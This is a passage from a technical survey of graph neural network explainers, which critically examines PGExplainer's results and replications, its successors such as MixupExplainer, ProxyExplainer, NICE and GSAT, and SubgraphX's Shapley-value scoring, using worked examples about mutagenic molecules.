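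The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

| Dataset | Gradient | Attention | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.815 | 0.925 | 0.963 ± 0.011 |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.945 ± 0.019 |
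| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.987 ± 0.007 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.612 | 0.875 | 0.907 ± 0.014 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.717 | 0.674 | 0.742 | 0.926 ± 0.021 |
| MUTAG | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.873 ± 0.013 |

(The 2020 paper has the gradient and attention scores for Tree-Grid the other way round. The values here are those of the extended paper, which agree with Ying and colleagues.)

PGExplainer had the highest score on all six datasets. Luo and colleagues report relative gains of up to 13.0 percent for node classification, on BA-Community, and 24.7 percent for graph classification, on BA-2motifs. The 24.7 percent gain is over GNNExplainer, which wasn't the best alternative on that dataset. A gradient method that scores nodes and averages the scores of each edge's endpoints reached 0.773, and PGExplainer's gain over it is about 20 percent. On MUTAG, the reported gain of 11.5 percent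 is over the best alternative, a different gradient method.

Luo and colleagues reported standard deviations, over ten runs, only for PGExplainer's scores. This is probably because they copied GNNExplainer's four node-classification scores from Ying and colleagues, whose published scores match theirs to the third decimal. If so, the two explainers were tested on separately trained copies of the target model, and the gaps of 0.03 to 0.04 on three of the datasets deserve less weight than the larger ones. The extended paper adds standard deviations for GNNExplainer on the two graph-classification datasets but not on the four node-classification datasets.

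In the *Supplementary Material*, Luo and colleagues also test how many training instances PGExplainer needs. They trained it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 instances, used half of the rest for validation, and measured the AUC on the other half. With more training instances, the average AUC rose and the spread between runs narrowed, but a few instances already gave relatively good results. In BA-Shapes, an unseen instance is usually a node in another copy of the same house motif, so the test requires little generalization. Luo and colleagues also used the validation instances to tune the method's settings. If they tuned for AUC, they needed to know the motifs, which a user wouldn't know.

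An AUC against planted motifs measures agreement with the rule that generated the labels, whether or not the target model follows that rule. The extended paper adds a test on the model itself, which removes edges in order of their scores and records how fast the model's accuracy falls. On both datasets tested, BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid, accuracy fell faster with PGExplainer's ranking than with GNNExplainer's. This supports the claim that PGExplainer's top edges matter to the model, but it is again a deletion test. Neither version of the paper reports how often the top k edges alone preserve the predicted label, which is the property the loss is meant to ensure.

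### Inference time and training time

On the six datasets, a trained PGExplainer explained a prediction 12 to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. This comparison includes the time GNNExplainer spends on optimization but not the time spent training PGExplainer's network. Luo and colleagues argued that the training time could be left out because PGExplainer needs few training instances. A reviewer noted that the total training time was missing, and the extended paper reports it.

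If those figures are the time for one complete training run, they show how many predictions a user has to explain before PGExplainer saves time overall:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, per explanation | PGExplainer, per explanation | PGExplainer, training | Explanations needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 651 ms | 11 ms | 4.6 s | 8 |
| BA-Community | 697 ms | 24 ms | 25.4 s | 38 |
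| Tree-Cycles | 690 ms | 6 ms | 6.1 s | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 713 ms | 7 ms | 18.5 s | 27 |
| BA-2motifs | 935 ms | 80 ms | 9.9 s | 12 |
| MUTAG | 410 ms | 10 ms | 42.6 s | 107 |

The last column follows from the others. GNNExplainer is faster on every dataset for explaining a single prediction. At these rates, explaining 10,000 molecules from MUTAG would take about 68 minutes with GNNExplainer and about two and a half minutes with PGExplainer, including training. The user has to retrain PGExplainer for each new target model because its network takes that model's embeddings as input.

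### Replication, and a different target model

Holdijk, Boon, Henckens and de Jong re-implemented PGExplainer for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020. They confirmed the original paper's main claim, that PGExplainer outperforms GNNExplainer, but found inconsistencies between the paper and its published code.

One problem Holdijk and colleagues found was that batch normalization had stayed in training mode during evaluation. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread. During training, it computes these statistics from the current data, but during evaluation it should use fixed values stored from training. In training mode, reweighting one edge can change the statistics and therefore the values of nodes that the edge's messages never reach. The explainer then explains a model that behaves somewhat differently from the one a user would deploy.

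Holdijk and colleagues also doubted that the evaluation was a valid test of explanations. The notes accompanying the original PGExplainer code, in Lustrewilkin's copy, *PGExplainer*, recommend the replication but point out that it used different target models.

The choice of target model mattered a great deal. Luo and colleagues' own experiments had used the model designed for GNNExplainer. For the extended paper, they repeated the comparison on a standard graph convolutional network (GCN), using Holdijk and colleagues' implementation.

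| Dataset | Test accuracy, original model | Test accuracy, GCN | GNNExplainer's AUC on the GCN | PGExplainer's AUC on the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2motifs | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| MUTAG | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

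PGExplainer still scored higher on all of the six datasets except Tree-Grid, but its AUC on BA-2motifs fell from 0.926 to 0.566, not far above that of a random ranking. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the GCN's weaker performance. That may explain the drop on BA-Community, where accuracy fell by 22 points, but not the one on Tree-Grid, where PGExplainer's AUC fell by 0.22 although accuracy was almost the same. It also can't explain GNNExplainer's drop on BA-Shapes, where the GCN was the more accurate of the two models.

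It's also possible that the explainers missed edges that the GCN used, or that the GCN reached the right labels without relying on the motif edges. In the second case, a faithful explanation should score badly. The AUC can't distinguish between these two causes, so the evidence that PGExplainer outperforms GNNExplainer is stronger than the evidence that its explanations are accurate.

### The dispute over the word "global"

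Luo and colleagues claim that PGExplainer explains single predictions "with a global view of the GNN model". A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers questioned the claim that PGExplainer offers global explanations. One argued that the method remains local because each explanation applies to a single node or graph, and that sharing a network would change this only if people could interpret that network. The same reviewer pointed to the paper's opening figure, in which the explanation for several mutagenic molecules is the NO2 group. PGExplainer returns a set of edges for each molecule, and someone still has to find what those sets have in common. A second reviewer objected to the statement that GNNExplainer can't explain groups of predictions, because the GNNExplainer paper describes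 a way to align and combine explanations. The fourth reviewer thought "model-level explanation" was a suitable name.

In summarizing the reviewers' discussion, the meta-reviewer asked Luo and colleagues to avoid describing their work as "global explanations". The published paper uses the phrases "global understanding" of the model and "model-level explanations for each instance". The extended version again uses the original term, describing PGExplainer as naturally suited to providing global explanations.

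The reviewers have the stronger argument. PGExplainer stores what it learns about the model as a whole in the MLP's few thousand parameters, which are no easier to interpret than the target model's own. The MLP's inputs are embeddings, whose individual numbers have no stated meaning either. The output also doesn't show how the model combines the parts it uses. In the invented molecule, both nitro groups could score high whether the model's prediction requires both groups, requires at least one, or depends on how many there are.

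Explanations of different graphs are comparable because the same network scores every edge. A user can collect the top edges from a thousand molecules and look for recurring fragments without worrying that separate optimizations settled on different but equally good answers. Comparison is easiest when all the graphs have the same nodes. In the extended paper, Luo and colleagues explain a model that sorts 460 people into two groups by their brain networks, each with the same 76 regions. They average the importance of each region over all 460 people, and the result correlates moderately with the pattern from an earlier statistical analysis (r = 0.33, p = 0.003). This correlation measures how well the explanations match what neuroscientists had found in similar data, not whether they show what the model used. For graphs without matching nodes, such as molecules, the user has to find the common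 pattern in a separate step.

Another result in the extended paper suggests that a simple shared network is enough for the benchmarks. Luo and colleagues replaced the MLP with other networks, including a linear function, on four of the datasets and found that the explanations were about as good. For a node's prediction, a linear function scores an edge as the sum of three terms, one for each of the edge's endpoints and one for the node v whose prediction is being explained. The term for v adds the same amount to every edge, so it can't affect their ranking. A linear explainer therefore can't rank the same edges differently for different nodes, which is the reason the design includes z(v). Only two of the six datasets are for graph classification, so at least two of the four tested must have been for node classification. On those, losing this ability seems to have made little difference to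 the scores.

Sharing one network also makes unusual predictions harder to explain well, because the loss is a sum over all the training instances. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training molecules get their label because of a nitro group and the other ten because of a different fragment. The ten contribute only a small part of the total loss, so a network that always scores nitro bonds highly can achieve a low total loss while explaining those ten badly. GNNExplainer would run a separate optimization for each of the ten. With PGExplainer, the user can find such failures by running the target model on the top k edges of each molecule and checking whether it still predicts the same label.

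## Later parametric explainers and the faults they address

PGExplainer's successors mostly keep its shared edge-scoring network and change one step around it. Dongsheng Luo, PGExplainer's first author, also co-wrote MixupExplainer, ProxyExplainer and the Factorized Explainer, which correct faults in the original method.

### Distribution shift during training

A parametric explainer learns from the target model's outputs on graphs with missing or weakened edges. The target model was not trained on such graphs, a mismatch called distribution shift. Its output may therefore change because important edges were removed or weakened, or just because the graph differs from the training graphs.

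In an invented example, every molecule in a training set has a carbon skeleton, and the mutagenic ones also have a nitro group. A classifier adds 3 for the skeleton and 4 for the nitro group, and gives the label "mutagenic" the probability σ(s − 5), where s is the total.

| Input | s | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton and nitro group | 7 | 0.88 |
| Skeleton alone | 3 | 0.12 |
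| Nitro group alone | 4 | 0.27 |

The two classes differ only in the nitro group, but the model doesn't predict the same label when given that group alone. Its output drops from 0.88 to 0.27 because the skeleton is missing, even though the skeleton doesn't distinguish the classes, since every training molecule has one. An explainer that learns from these outputs will add skeleton bonds to its explanations.

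The explainer is right to do so by the strict definition, since the nitro group alone isn't sufficient for this classifier. But a user probably wants to know what separates this molecule from a harmless one. The repairs therefore change the criterion slightly, to whether the explanation preserves the prediction inside a graph of the usual kind.

Real benchmarks have the same imbalance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* that an NO2 group has only two bonds, far fewer than a typical molecule in the MUTAG dataset.

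### Borrowing the rest of another graph

Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, put the explanation into an ordinary-looking graph before the target model judges it. To explain graph a, their method picks another graph b at random and scores the edges of both. It then joins the explanation of a to the remainder of b with a few random edges, and compares the model's output on the mixture with its original prediction for a. The edges of the mixed graph have these weights:

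λM(a) for the edges of a

1 − λM(b) for the edges of b

M(a) and M(b) are the explainer's mask weights, and λ is a setting that defaults to 1. In the invented example, the nitro group of a is added to the skeleton of b, the total returns to 7, and the model outputs 0.88 again.

This works only if the remainder of b, which is whatever the explainer currently leaves out, is unrelated to the label. Suppose b is mutagenic and the explainer hasn't yet learned to select nitro bonds. The remainder then includes b's nitro group, so the mixture scores at least 7 even if the explanation of a is empty. Zhang and colleagues consider it safe to assume that the remainder is independent of the label. Their proof that mixing reduces the shift also assumes that explanations and remainders occur independently of each other in the data. That may well be false for molecules, because some chemical groups tend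 to attach to particular structures.

The gains over PGExplainer vary a lot. The AUC against the known motifs rose from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2motifs and from 0.829 to 0.955 on BA-Community, but by only 0.012 on Tree-Cycles. On MUTAG, it rose from 0.843 to 0.871, which could be noise because the standard deviations were about 0.08. The difference between BA-2motifs and Tree-Cycles fits the diagnosis, since Tree-Cycles had little shift to repair. The model's embedding of the correct motif there already had a cosine similarity of 0.962 to its embedding of the full graph, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.579 on BA-2motifs.

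The results for λ fit the theory less well. The best value on BA-2motifs was 0.1. Taken literally, the formula then gives the explanation of a at most a tenth of its normal weight and leaves b's own motif with at least nine tenths. The target model's input is therefore mostly b, including the part that determines b's label, which does not match the substitution that the theory describes.

### Generating a proxy graph

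Chen and colleagues reject the independence assumption. Their method, ProxyExplainer, takes the remainder from the same graph and alters it with a generator. An edge-scoring network like PGExplainer's first picks the explanation, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, reconstructs it. A second autoencoder compresses the remainder into a range of possible codes, draws one at random and decodes it into a varied remainder. The two parts form the proxy graph, which goes to the target model. Training alternates between several updates of the generator, which train it to make the proxy graph resemble the original, and one update of the explainer.

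The proxies resemble the original graphs more closely than PGExplainer's explanations do. Chen and colleagues compare node degrees, clustering and spectra with those of the original graphs, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. On MUTAG, the summed distance was 1.032 for the correct motifs, 0.813 for PGExplainer's explanations and 0.317 for the proxies. ProxyExplainer also had the highest AUC on all six datasets. On MUTAG it scored 0.977, compared with 0.832 for PGExplainer and 0.863 for MixupExplainer. On Benzene, a set of molecules where the correct explanation is a benzene ring, MixupExplainer scored 0.611, well below PGExplainer's 0.793, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the independence assumption.

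However, taking the remainder from the same graph creates another problem. If the explanation misses the nitro group, the group is in the remainder, and the generator's loss rewards rebuilding it. The target model can then return the right label even though the explanation is wrong. ProxyExplainer relies on the random variation to destroy whatever the explanation missed, but its loss has no term that measures whether this happens.

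The fidelity scores, which Chen and colleagues correct for distribution shift, are a further reason for caution. On MUTAG, Fid− improved only from 0.148 for PGExplainer to 0.145, so the new explanations match the known chemistry much better but preserve the model's predictions about as well as PGExplainer's do.

### Noise instead of removal

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, attribute part of the shift to masking itself. They used the correct explanations as masks, which ruled out bad edge choices as the cause, and the model's embeddings still moved away from those of the original graphs. Multiplying a message by a small number removes information but also shortens the message vector, and the model may be reacting to the change in length.

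They derive a bound for one layer. If ρ is the mask weight of an edge and η is its share of the total squared length of all messages, masking multiplies the average squared length by at most

1 − Σ (1 − ρ²)η

If two messages are equally long and one is masked at 0.5, the factor is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Every layer applies the mask again, so the shrinkage accumulates with depth.

NICE replaces the lost part of each message m with noise:

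√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Here ε has the same length as m but points in a random direction. At ρ = 1 the message is intact, and at ρ = 0 it is pure noise. Ordinary masking with a weight of 0.25 shrinks the message (3, 4) from length 5 to 1.25. With the same weight, NICE keeps the expected squared length at 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 25 = 25, because the noise is equally likely to point with or against the message, so the cross terms average to zero.

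A network then learns a value of ρ for each edge by jointly minimizing the average loss of confidence in the original label, the variation in that loss across noise samples, and the sum of the ρ values. To produce the explanation, NICE starts from full noise, gradually raises every ρ to its learned level, and scores each edge by the part of the recovery that comes from restoring it. These scores, rather than the learned ρ values, are the explanation.

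NICE had the highest AUC on all eight molecular datasets tested. Its lead over the next-best method was small on Mutagenicity (0.871 vs. 0.856 for PGExplainer) and large on Rings-Max (0.842 vs. 0.707).

In one supporting experiment, on Rings-Max, Luo, Yin and colleagues kept either the correct edges or random ones and perturbed all the others. With masking, the model's confidence fell by a normalized 0.36 when the correct edges were kept and 0.48 when random ones were. With noise, it fell by 0.14 and 0.13. They take the smaller drops as evidence that noise keeps the model closer to its normal operation. But with noise, the drop barely depended on which edges were kept, and an explainer has to learn from that difference. The standard deviations are large, however, and NICE's high AUC suggests that some signal gets through. Noise also produces messages of the right length in random directions,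 which were not part of the model's training.

The same paper retests ProxyExplainer, and the results conflict with the original ones on all four datasets the two papers share. The table gives the AUC.

| Dataset | PGExplainer, Chen and colleagues | ProxyExplainer, Chen and colleagues | PGExplainer, NICE paper | ProxyExplainer, NICE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.832 | 0.977 | 0.856 | 0.664 |
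| Benzene | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.605 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 | 0.758 | 0.835 | 0.656 |

ProxyExplainer scores below PGExplainer on seven of the NICE paper's eight datasets. This is a competitor's rerun on a different target architecture, so it doesn't settle which numbers are right, but it does show that ProxyExplainer's gain can't be assumed to hold on a new model. PGExplainer's own scores also vary between papers. Its AUC on BA-2motifs is 0.926 in the original paper, 0.566 in the extended paper's test on a GCN, 0.679 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 0.734 in Chen and colleagues' tests. That spread is wider than any gain over PGExplainer that the three repair papers report.

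### Scoring each edge from its surroundings

Even if every graph resembled the target model's training data, PGExplainer could still fail because of what its objective rewards and the limits on what its edge scores can express. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2023) examines both problems.

Researchers often describe GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as versions of the graph information bottleneck, which looks for the explanation G′ that minimizes

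I(G, G′) + α H(Y | G′)

The first term measures how much information the explanation contains about the graph G, the second measures how uncertain the label Y remains given the explanation, and α sets the balance. Huang and colleagues prove that this objective has trivial solutions in every task where a fixed rule determines the label. Suppose every molecule contains both a carbon–carbon and a carbon–hydrogen bond. An explainer could return a carbon–carbon bond for each mutagenic molecule and a carbon–hydrogen bond for each harmless one. The type of bond then identifies the label, so the second term is zero. The explanation contains no other information about the molecule, so the first term is as small as it can be without losing the label. The explainer therefore scores extremely well even though its explanations are worthless.

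Cross-entropy on the target model's output rules out such codes unless the model happens to assign them the intended label. A lone carbon–carbon bond, for example, passes only if the model itself classifies it as "mutagenic". GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both use cross-entropy already, so the trivial solutions are a flaw in the theory behind them and don't show that either method fails in practice. Huang and colleagues give a better reason for using cross-entropy, which earlier work had presented as a computational convenience.

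Their second argument does apply to PGExplainer itself. With a three-layer target model, an embedding reflects only the nodes within three hops, so the score of an edge can't depend on anything farther away. Take molecules in which either an NO2 group or an NH2 group is enough for the label "mutagenic", and let the explanation have at most two bonds, the size of one group. The explanation should then be whichever group is present, or just one of them if the molecule has both. But when the groups are far apart, the scores PGExplainer gives the NO2 bonds can't depend on whether there is also an NH2 group. If it scores both groups highly, the explanation exceeds the limit in molecules that have both, while scoring NH2 low makes it miss the group in molecules where NH2 is the only cause.

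The formal theorem is less clear-cut than this example because it limits the average size of explanations, not the size of each one. If each group occurs in a third of the molecules, returning each one wherever it occurs gives an average of about 1.3 bonds, which is within a limit of two. The published proof outline doesn't cover this case. It is also debatable whether returning both groups is a fault, since a chemist may prefer to see both.

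K-FactExplainer addresses this fault by training k edge-scoring networks instead of one. Another network takes the embeddings of the whole graph and assigns a weight to each scorer, and the final probability of an edge is the weighted average of the k scores. One scorer can specialize in NO2 and another in NH2, and the weighting network can give all the weight to one of them when both groups are present.

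To test this, Huang and colleagues built BA-4motifs, a synthetic dataset with two possible motifs per class, and measured how much of the best-covered motif appears among the top edges. PGExplainer covered 43 percent and K-FactExplainer with three scorers covered 71 percent, while the AUC rose only from 0.755 to 0.789. On MUTAG, the AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.915. Explanations are still fast, taking 5.8 milliseconds with 60 scorers, compared with 2.5 for PGExplainer. The BA-2motifs result is unclear because the paper's main comparison gives an AUC of 0.821, but the AUC in its breakdown by number of scorers never exceeds 0.588.

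Some of the gain from extra scorers has a different cause. On BA-Community, extra scorers also raised the AUC, from 0.850 with one to 0.952 with 60. Huang and colleagues suspected that the target model's 20-number embeddings lose information and that many weak scorers partly make up for it. When they widened the embeddings to 80 numbers, the AUC stayed at about 0.89 however many scorers they used.

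The method still cannot separate two identical nitro groups with matching embeddings, because every scorer gives them the same score, whatever the weighting. It also averages probabilities instead of choosing one scorer. If the explanation is either the path a–b–c or the path a–d–c, equal weights on two scorers give each of the four edges a probability of 1/2, and a single independent mask fails in the same way.

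*PAGE*, by Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024), generates the mask for the whole graph at once. An autoencoder compresses the graph's nodes into short vectors, and training concentrates the information that predicts the target model's output in some of their dimensions. A small network, the discriminator, learns to predict the output from those dimensions and then guides the encoder's training. The decoder turns those dimensions into the mask. Qiu and colleagues call the dimensions causal, but they mean that the dimensions correlate with the model's predictions. The encoder is a two-layer GCN and the decoder scores an edge by comparing its endpoints' vectors, so the scores are still local in Huang and colleagues' sense. Training still feeds masked graphs to the target model, so the distribution shift remains.

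### Masking messages layer by layer

PGExplainer and GNNExplainer give each edge one weight for the whole computation, although the target model uses each edge once per layer. In the chain a–b–c from the first example of message passing, a two-layer prediction at a depends on the message c sends to b in the first layer, but not on the one it sends in the second, which reaches b too late to affect a. A single weight for the edge b–c can't show that the edge matters in one layer and not in the other.

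GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, has a separate gate z for each message in each layer. When a gate closes, it replaces the message m with a learned vector b, the baseline, instead of deleting it:

z · m + (1 − z) · b

All messages in a layer share one baseline. Many messages matter to a GNN only because it relies on receiving a certain number of them, and the baseline fills their places. GraphMask's use of a baseline has the same purpose as NICE's noise and preceded it by about six years.

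A small network computes each gate from the message and the current vectors of its two endpoints. It uses only what the target model has computed up to that point, whereas PGExplainer scores edges from the last layer's embeddings. Schlichtkrull and colleagues withhold the later layers because an explainer with access to the outcome can pick whatever minimal evidence would reproduce it. Training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the change in the model's output within a tolerance that the user sets. The gates come from a distribution that can produce exact zeros, so a closed gate passes none of the original message.

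In the coloured-star test, GraphMask had a small lead over GNNExplainer when both optimized a separate mask for each example, and its gates and baselines may account for that lead. But most of GraphMask's improvement came from sharing one network across examples.

A real question-answering model with three layers better illustrates the value of treating layers separately. Just over half of the messages that GraphMask kept were in the first layer. The most common edge type made up 73.5 percent of all edges, and GraphMask kept messages along these edges only in the first layer. A single weight per edge could not have shown these differences between layers.

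A closed gate in GraphMask means that a constant can replace the content of a message. The receiving node still gets the constant, so a closed gate doesn't show that the edge is irrelevant, though it is easy to misread it that way. If a model decides by counting neighbours, the constants preserve the count, and GraphMask could close every gate even though the edges determine the prediction.

### Training the mask together with the classifier

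All these methods explain a model after training. *GSAT* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) belongs to the other family, which Kakkad and colleagues call self-interpretable models. One module selects a subgraph, which serves as the explanation, and a second predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Both modules learn together from the classification loss.

GSAT limits how much information passes through the selection. Each edge has a probability π of staying in the graph, and a penalty pulls that probability towards a fixed value r:

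π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r))

Chen and colleagues borrow this penalty for ProxyExplainer. With r = 0.5, it is 0 for π = 0.5, 0.37 for π = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.69 for π = 1. An ordinary size penalty pushes every edge towards removal, but this one pushes each edge's probability towards r, which leaves its inclusion random. An edge that doesn't affect the label can stay at r. An edge that the classifier needs gets a higher probability despite the penalty, because its random absence would cause errors. The edges that rise well above r form the explanation.

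GSAT removes the distribution shift by training its classifier on randomly thinned graphs, but its mask explains that new classifier rather than a model already in use. Suppose a company's model recognizes mutagenic molecules by a carbon ring that happens to accompany nitro groups in the training data. GSAT's classifier might rely on the nitro groups instead, and its mask would then highlight nitro bonds. That could be correct for the new classifier but wrong for the company's model. Comparing the two models' predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the ring and the nitro group occur together. GNNExplainer's attention baseline had the same problem, because its weights came from a separately trained network.

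The objection no longer applies if the company replaces its old model with the new one, although a mask can be misleading even about the classifier it was trained with. Replacing the model may also reduce accuracy, which Kakkad and colleagues name as a major drawback of self-interpretable models, and it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision the old model already made.

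## Searching for a subgraph: SubgraphX

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and most of PGExplainer's successors learn a weight for each edge and then use the weights to select a subgraph. SubgraphX instead scores whole candidate subgraphs and returns the best one it finds. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as the first attempt to explain GNNs by identifying subgraphs directly. SubgraphX needs only the target model's inputs and outputs, so it also works when the user can query the model but cannot see its internals.

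### Pruning the graph node by node

The search builds a tree whose root is the full graph, or the node's computation graph if the prediction is for a single node. Each move deletes one node and its edges. If the deletion breaks the graph into pieces, the search keeps only the largest, so every position in the tree is a connected subgraph. A path ends when the subgraph has no more than N_min nodes, a limit the user sets.

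There are far too many paths to follow them all. SubgraphX chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. For each move a at position N, the search records three numbers. C is how often it has taken the move, Q is the average score of the subgraphs at the ends of those paths, and R is the score of the subgraph that the move produces immediately. The search takes the move with the highest value of

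Q(N, a) + λ · R(N, a) · √(ΣC) / (1 + C(N, a))

where ΣC adds up the counts of all the moves at N. The first term favors moves that have led to good subgraphs. The second favors moves that look promising but that the search has seldom tried, and λ sets the balance between the two. At the end of a path, the search updates the records of every move along it and starts again from the root.

Suppose the search has taken one move three times, with Q = 0.5 and R = 0.6, and has never taken another, with R = 0.5. At λ = 10, the value used in most of the original experiments, the first move scores 0.5 + 2.6 = 3.1 and the second scores 8.7, so the search tries the second. Q has little influence here because it can't exceed 1 when the model's output is a probability. The experiments used only 20 paths per explanation, so the visit counts stayed too low to shrink the second term much.

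On the first visit to a position, ΣC and every Q are normally zero, so all the moves tie. The code in DIG, the authors' software library, then takes the first move on its list, so the order of the list matters. SubgraphX considers at most 12 nodes for deletion at each position, starting with either the least connected or the best connected. On 50 molecules, starting with the least connected took 107 seconds per explanation and reached a Fid+ of 0.66, compared with 22 seconds and 0.61 when starting with the best connected. Deleting a well-connected atom is more likely to break up the molecule, which shortens the path but skips candidates.

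The published algorithm returns the highest-scoring subgraph among the ends of the search paths. DIG's version returns the highest-scoring subgraph from anywhere in the tree that fits a separate size limit. Both results depend heavily on the size limit because the score doesn't penalize size.

### Shapley values for the two nitro groups

SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, with parts of the graph as the players and the model's output as the payoff divided among them. Yuan and colleagues use a simpler score, the model's output on the subgraph alone, as a baseline, but object that it ignores how the subgraph interacts with the rest of the graph.

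To compute it, add the players one at a time and record how much each raises the output. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. The invented molecule with nitro groups A and B and ring R has six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, R | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A, R, B | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B, A, R | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| B, R, A | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
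| R, A, B | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| R, B, A | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.023 |

The averages add up to 0.90, the difference between the output for the full molecule (0.95) and for the empty one (0.05). The general formula groups the orders by the set S of players that come before the one in question:

φ(G_s) = Σ [|S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|!] · [f(S ∪ G_s) − f(S)]

P is the set of all players, f is the model's output, and the sum runs over every set S of players other than G_s. SubgraphX treats the whole candidate subgraph G_s as one player and each remaining node as another. With the three parts of the molecule in place of single atoms, the candidates score as follows:

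| Candidate | Shapley value | Fid− | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.023 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.438 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| A+R | 0.455 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| A+B | 0.870 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| A+B+R | 0.900 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The Shapley value mixes sufficiency and necessity. When S is empty, it measures what the candidate achieves alone, which is close to a test of sufficiency. When S contains everything else, it measures how much the output drops without the candidate, which is Fid+. Each of these cases has a weight of 1/|P|. A five-atom candidate in a 25-atom molecule gives 21 players, so the two cases together have less than 10 percent of the weight. The rest goes to partial molecules. A's score of 0.438 averages contributions above 0.8 without B and of 0.04 with B, so A's contribution is not near 0.438 in any single context.

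Although A alone is a correct factual explanation, SubgraphX favors larger candidates if the size limit allows them. It also returns only connected subgraphs, so if A and B are joined only through the ring, it can't return A+B without the ring atoms between them, whether or not the model uses those atoms.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the Shapley value guarantees correct and fair explanations because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. One axiom requires the players' values to add up to the total payoff. But the axioms govern how to divide one payoff among one set of players. SubgraphX compares candidates from different games, since each candidate merges different nodes into a single player. The axioms don't imply that the candidate with the highest value is the best explanation.

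### Sampling contexts near the subgraph

With 20 other atoms, there are 2^20 (about a million) possible sets S, and each requires two runs of the model. SubgraphX therefore draws 100 sets at random and averages the candidate's contributions. It also limits the other players to nodes within L edges of the candidate, where L is the number of layers in the target model, on the grounds that a subgraph interacts mostly with that region.

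A plain average estimates the Shapley value only if each set is drawn with the right frequency. One way to ensure this is to draw a random order of the players and take those that come before the candidate. Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, does this in its *Shapley Value Sampling*. The published SubgraphX algorithm doesn't specify how to draw the sets. If every set were equally likely, A and B would each get 0.435 and R would get 0.02. These values are close to the Shapley values here, and they equal the weights in the linear surrogate fitted to this molecule earlier.

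With 100 random orders, the estimate for A has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the true gap of 0.017 between A and A+R. Repeated runs can therefore rank either one higher, just as they can pick either A or B when only one group fits within the size limit.

Restricting the calculation to nearby nodes can change the score much more. The published algorithm leaves nodes outside the neighbourhood out of every sampled context. If the ring is within A's range but B is not, A shares no credit with B, and its score rises from 0.438 to 0.83. If the algorithm instead kept distant nodes in every context, A would score 0.04. This can happen even in small molecules. The nitrogen atoms of two nitro groups on opposite corners of a six-atom ring are five bonds apart, which puts them out of each other's range in the three-layer target models used in the original experiments.

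SubgraphX treats a node as "absent" by setting its features to zero while leaving the node and its edges in place, because GNNs can be very sensitive to changes in structure. The target model therefore never receives the candidate subgraph as a separate graph during scoring. On the synthetic datasets, every node's features are all ones, so the zeros used in scoring did not appear in the training data.

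### The 2021 experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared the explainers on six combinations of dataset and target model. The datasets included sentences converted into graphs, as well as MUTAG, which here means a set of 188 molecules rather than the larger Mutagenicity benchmark. At similar sparsity, SubgraphX had the highest Fid+ on five of the six combinations, and PGExplainer was slightly ahead on the sixth, BA-Shapes.

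The examples are harder to judge. SubgraphX highlighted carbon rings in two molecules that the model classified as mutagenic, which the paper presents as agreement with chemistry. As with GNNExplainer's carbon rings, that agreement doesn't show what the model relied on. A more useful example is a negative film review that the model classified as positive. SubgraphX selected the phrase "truly going to inspire", which plausibly caused the error.

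The timings come from 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, from BBBP, a dataset about crossing the blood–brain barrier.

| Method | Time per explanation | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| Same search, 1,000 samples from the whole graph | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| Same search, exact Shapley values within L edges | over 10 hours | not available |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

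SubgraphX's fidelity is about three times that of the two mask methods, a gain of roughly 200 percent, though Yuan and colleagues describe it as 300 percent higher. They also say their approximations make the search 11 times faster than sampling from the whole graph, but the whole-graph version drew ten times as many samples, which probably explains most of the difference.

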